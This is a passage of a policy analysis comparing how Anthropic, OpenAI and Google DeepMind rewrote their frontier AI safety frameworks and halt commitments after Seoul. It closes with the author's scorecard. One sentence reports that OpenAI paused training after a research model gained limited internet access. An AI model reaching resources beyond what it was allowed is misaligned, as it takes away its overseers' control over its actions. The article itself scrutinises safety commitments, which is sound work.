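Johnston planned to keep the tracker up to date, but the Midas Project doesn't appear to have graded the new versions. The group still follows the companies through its Watchtower dashboard, which Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes as tracking changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them.

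### The new versions

Anthropic has revised its policy seven times since the deadline, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published at least one full rewrite.

| Framework | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, RSP 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a CBRN threshold for helping state programmes and split the AI research threshold in two |
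| RSP 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security has to stop |
| RSP 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy and made the duty to halt depend on competitors |
| RSP 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Adjusted the AI research threshold and added that Anthropic may pause in other cases too |
| RSP 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
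| RSP 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| RSP 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again |
| **OpenAI**, Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 | Kept only the "high" and "critical" levels and stopped tracking persuasion |
| **Google DeepMind**, Frontier Safety Framework 3 | 22 September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation and extended its coverage of misalignment and internal use |

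OpenAI has added to its practices in 2026 but, so far as is known, has not issued a third version of its framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company placed a model at the critical level for the first time. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still writing a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers the introduction of safety cases and a review before a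 model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

Google DeepMind may have revised its framework again since September 2025. The Future of Life Institute credited it with an update in July 2026, but the additions the institute listed match version 3.

### The halt commitment

A year after the companies promised at Seoul to stop if their safeguards fell short, Anthropic's policy still contained a similar promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet.

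In version 3.4, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. It promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

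Suppose Anthropic builds a model that can replace its research staff, but the company can't show that it can protect the weights from theft. A competitor with weak safeguards is three months behind. The Seoul text would require Anthropic to stop, but version 3.4 wouldn't, because Anthropic has no secure lead and its competitor isn't careful. Anthropic would instead have to publish a Risk Report, a new kind of document that assesses the dangers of its models and explains why the benefits justify them. If its case for going ahead relied heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report, and Anthropic could then go ahead.

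The two duties to delay also cover only models that have passed the AI research threshold. They wouldn't cover a model that could help a science graduate make a known biological weapon but couldn't automate research. For such a model, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It expects these protections to be adequate but doesn't promise to stop if they aren't, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two duties don't cover.

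OpenAI's current framework is closer to the Seoul text than Anthropic's. A model at the high level needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release, and a model at the critical level also needs them during development. But OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. The Seoul text doesn't allow this exception, nor does it allow Anthropic's approach of dropping the general duty and keeping it only for special cases.

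A rule like OpenAI's also depends on the company applying it as written. Gallagher describes the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated high for cybersecurity in February 2026. The framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment at that level, and OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not seem to meet the standard. It called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were only meant for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to measure. Mowshowitz and another commentator, Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to settle the dispute before the release.

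Google DeepMind already had the weakest halt language of the three in February 2025, and it doesn't seem to have made a firmer promise since. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments".

More broadly, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. Its reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, but the finding is clearly right about Anthropic. It is also right about OpenAI, although OpenAI removed less of its promise and the institute doesn't mention a pause in its recommendations to the company. The finding is harder to support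 from Google DeepMind's February 2025 text, which had little left to weaken.

### The companies' reasons

Anthropic says it made the change in response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

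OpenAI has a similar view. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes slowing development through collective action by the leading developers, together with government measures that change their incentives. Google's defence of its conditional clause leads to the same conclusion.

The argument shows that one company stopping alone wouldn't be enough, but not that it would achieve nothing, since nobody can steal or misuse a model that hasn't been built. The Seoul commitments were also an attempt at the coordination the companies now call for. Sixteen companies made the same promise at once so that each could expect the others to keep it. When one adds an exception for competitors' behaviour, the others have a reason to add one too. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anyone had tested it.

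Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gives a better reason. According to Gallagher, he said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting to them could mean a ruinous delay. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But a policy that lets the company admit a high risk and carry on might produce more honest reports. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if other companies' models are as dangerous.

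The Seoul clause on changing approaches as the science develops may help the companies. Anthropic has disclosed and explained its changes, as the clause requires, in a changelog and a public announcement of version 3.0. Anthropic said it abandoned fixed lists of future safeguards because it can't yet specify in detail what tests and protections more capable models will need, and the clause covers that scientific reason well. But its main reason for dropping the general halt commitment was competition, which isn't a development in the science. If the clause were read to protect any change a company explains, a company could drop every promise it made at Seoul by publishing its reasons.

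### Pauses since the rewrites

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down voluntarily in 2026. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he runs, had postponed the main training run of its next model. He still considered stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

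Anthropic's delay was to last at least six weeks, until January, while it improved its security and the model's alignment. Anthropic could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). But it continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026).

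The companies gave something up by pausing, which is better evidence of caution than a sentence in a policy. But these pauses don't replace the halt commitment, because each company chose when to stop and the conditions for resuming. Anthropic's written duty to delay depends on its having a secure lead, and Amodei's own account suggests that it rarely will. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as writing that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

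### The dispute over Anthropic's thresholds

The Midas Project had criticized Anthropic's policy before the 2026 rewrite. In *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark*, which the group published in July 2025, Kelly (2025) mainly objected that the thresholds were too high. In practice, Anthropic didn't have to add any safeguards until a model could either make effective compute grow a thousandfold within a year or let biologists with new PhDs approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Kelly thought models halfway to either point already warranted much stronger protection.

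Kelly also complained about last-minute changes that weakened the policy. Version 2.2 fits that description. Anthropic published it eight days before first applying the ASL-3 standard to a model, and the new version no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen if someone broke the model's safeguards than if an employee stole it. The argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it well before the standard took effect.

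Kelly's third complaint was unclear wording, a problem tylerjohnston had noticed two months earlier. Anthropic called its next AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, an ASL-4 threshold, but Johnston worked out that it required only ASL-3, which Anthropic had just put in place. A model could therefore gain the ability to do the work of Anthropic's entry-level researchers without triggering any new protection against theft or misuse. Anthropic would only have to add a written case that the model wasn't dangerously misaligned. Johnston was at least as worried about misuse as about misalignment, and wanted the threshold set much lower, at software tasks that take people two to eight hours.

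Version 3 of Anthropic's framework addresses part of Kelly's criticism. Under version 3.4, a model reaches the AI research threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), far below the thousandfold growth Kelly criticised.

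Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models, in a securities filing of 10 November quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

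Anthropic now plans much more at this threshold than ASL-3. It intends to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, to research defences against the best-resourced attackers, and to test its own safeguards more thoroughly than outside bounty hunters can. The testing deals directly with misuse, and according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved that goal for its biological weapons filters in October 2026, ahead of schedule.

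But Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmap as "not hard commitments". It lists security strong enough to resist leading state hackers only as a recommendation for the industry. So Johnston would find more safeguards in version 3 than in the policy he criticised, but still no rule requiring Anthropic to have them all working before it continues.

### Verdicts on the current frameworks

The verdicts in this table are the author's, not the Midas Project's. The author used the tracker's three categories, accepted a vague threshold as a threshold, and counted a company's conduct where there was evidence of it.

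| Seoul promise | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I. Assess risks** | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Partial |
| **II. Set thresholds** | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| **III. Choose mitigations** | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| **IV. Halt if mitigations fail** | Unfulfilled | Partial | Partial |
| **V. Keep investing and improving** | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |

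Google DeepMind does worse on assessing risks because of an episode that Gallagher describes. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations after a material increase in performance. It first said that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and then that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on a new model. Google may have tested Deep Think properly, but users had no published results to confirm this.

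On mitigations, all three companies have described many safeguards but left it unclear when they must use them. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous, Anthropic treats many of its measures as goals, and Google has presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry. The ratings for continued investment are generous, since none of the companies has promised a particular amount. Anthropic has the best evidence of continued investment, with dated goals and a public record of whether it meets them.

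The verdicts on halting are the most debatable. Anthropic fails because it has described in writing how it would proceed with a model whose risks it considered high. OpenAI still has a general rule against doing so, with an exception. Google DeepMind has required an approved safety case before general release, which meets part of paragraph IV, but it has never firmly promised to stop development. This scoring is hard on Anthropic because it penalises the company for being explicit about a choice that Google leaves open.

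By these verdicts, no company would now fulfil every component. But The Midas Project might be more lenient. It passed Google in February 2025 despite the conditional clause, and by that standard OpenAI and Google could well pass again. Anthropic would have more trouble because it has removed the general duty to halt that was in its policy when the project graded it.
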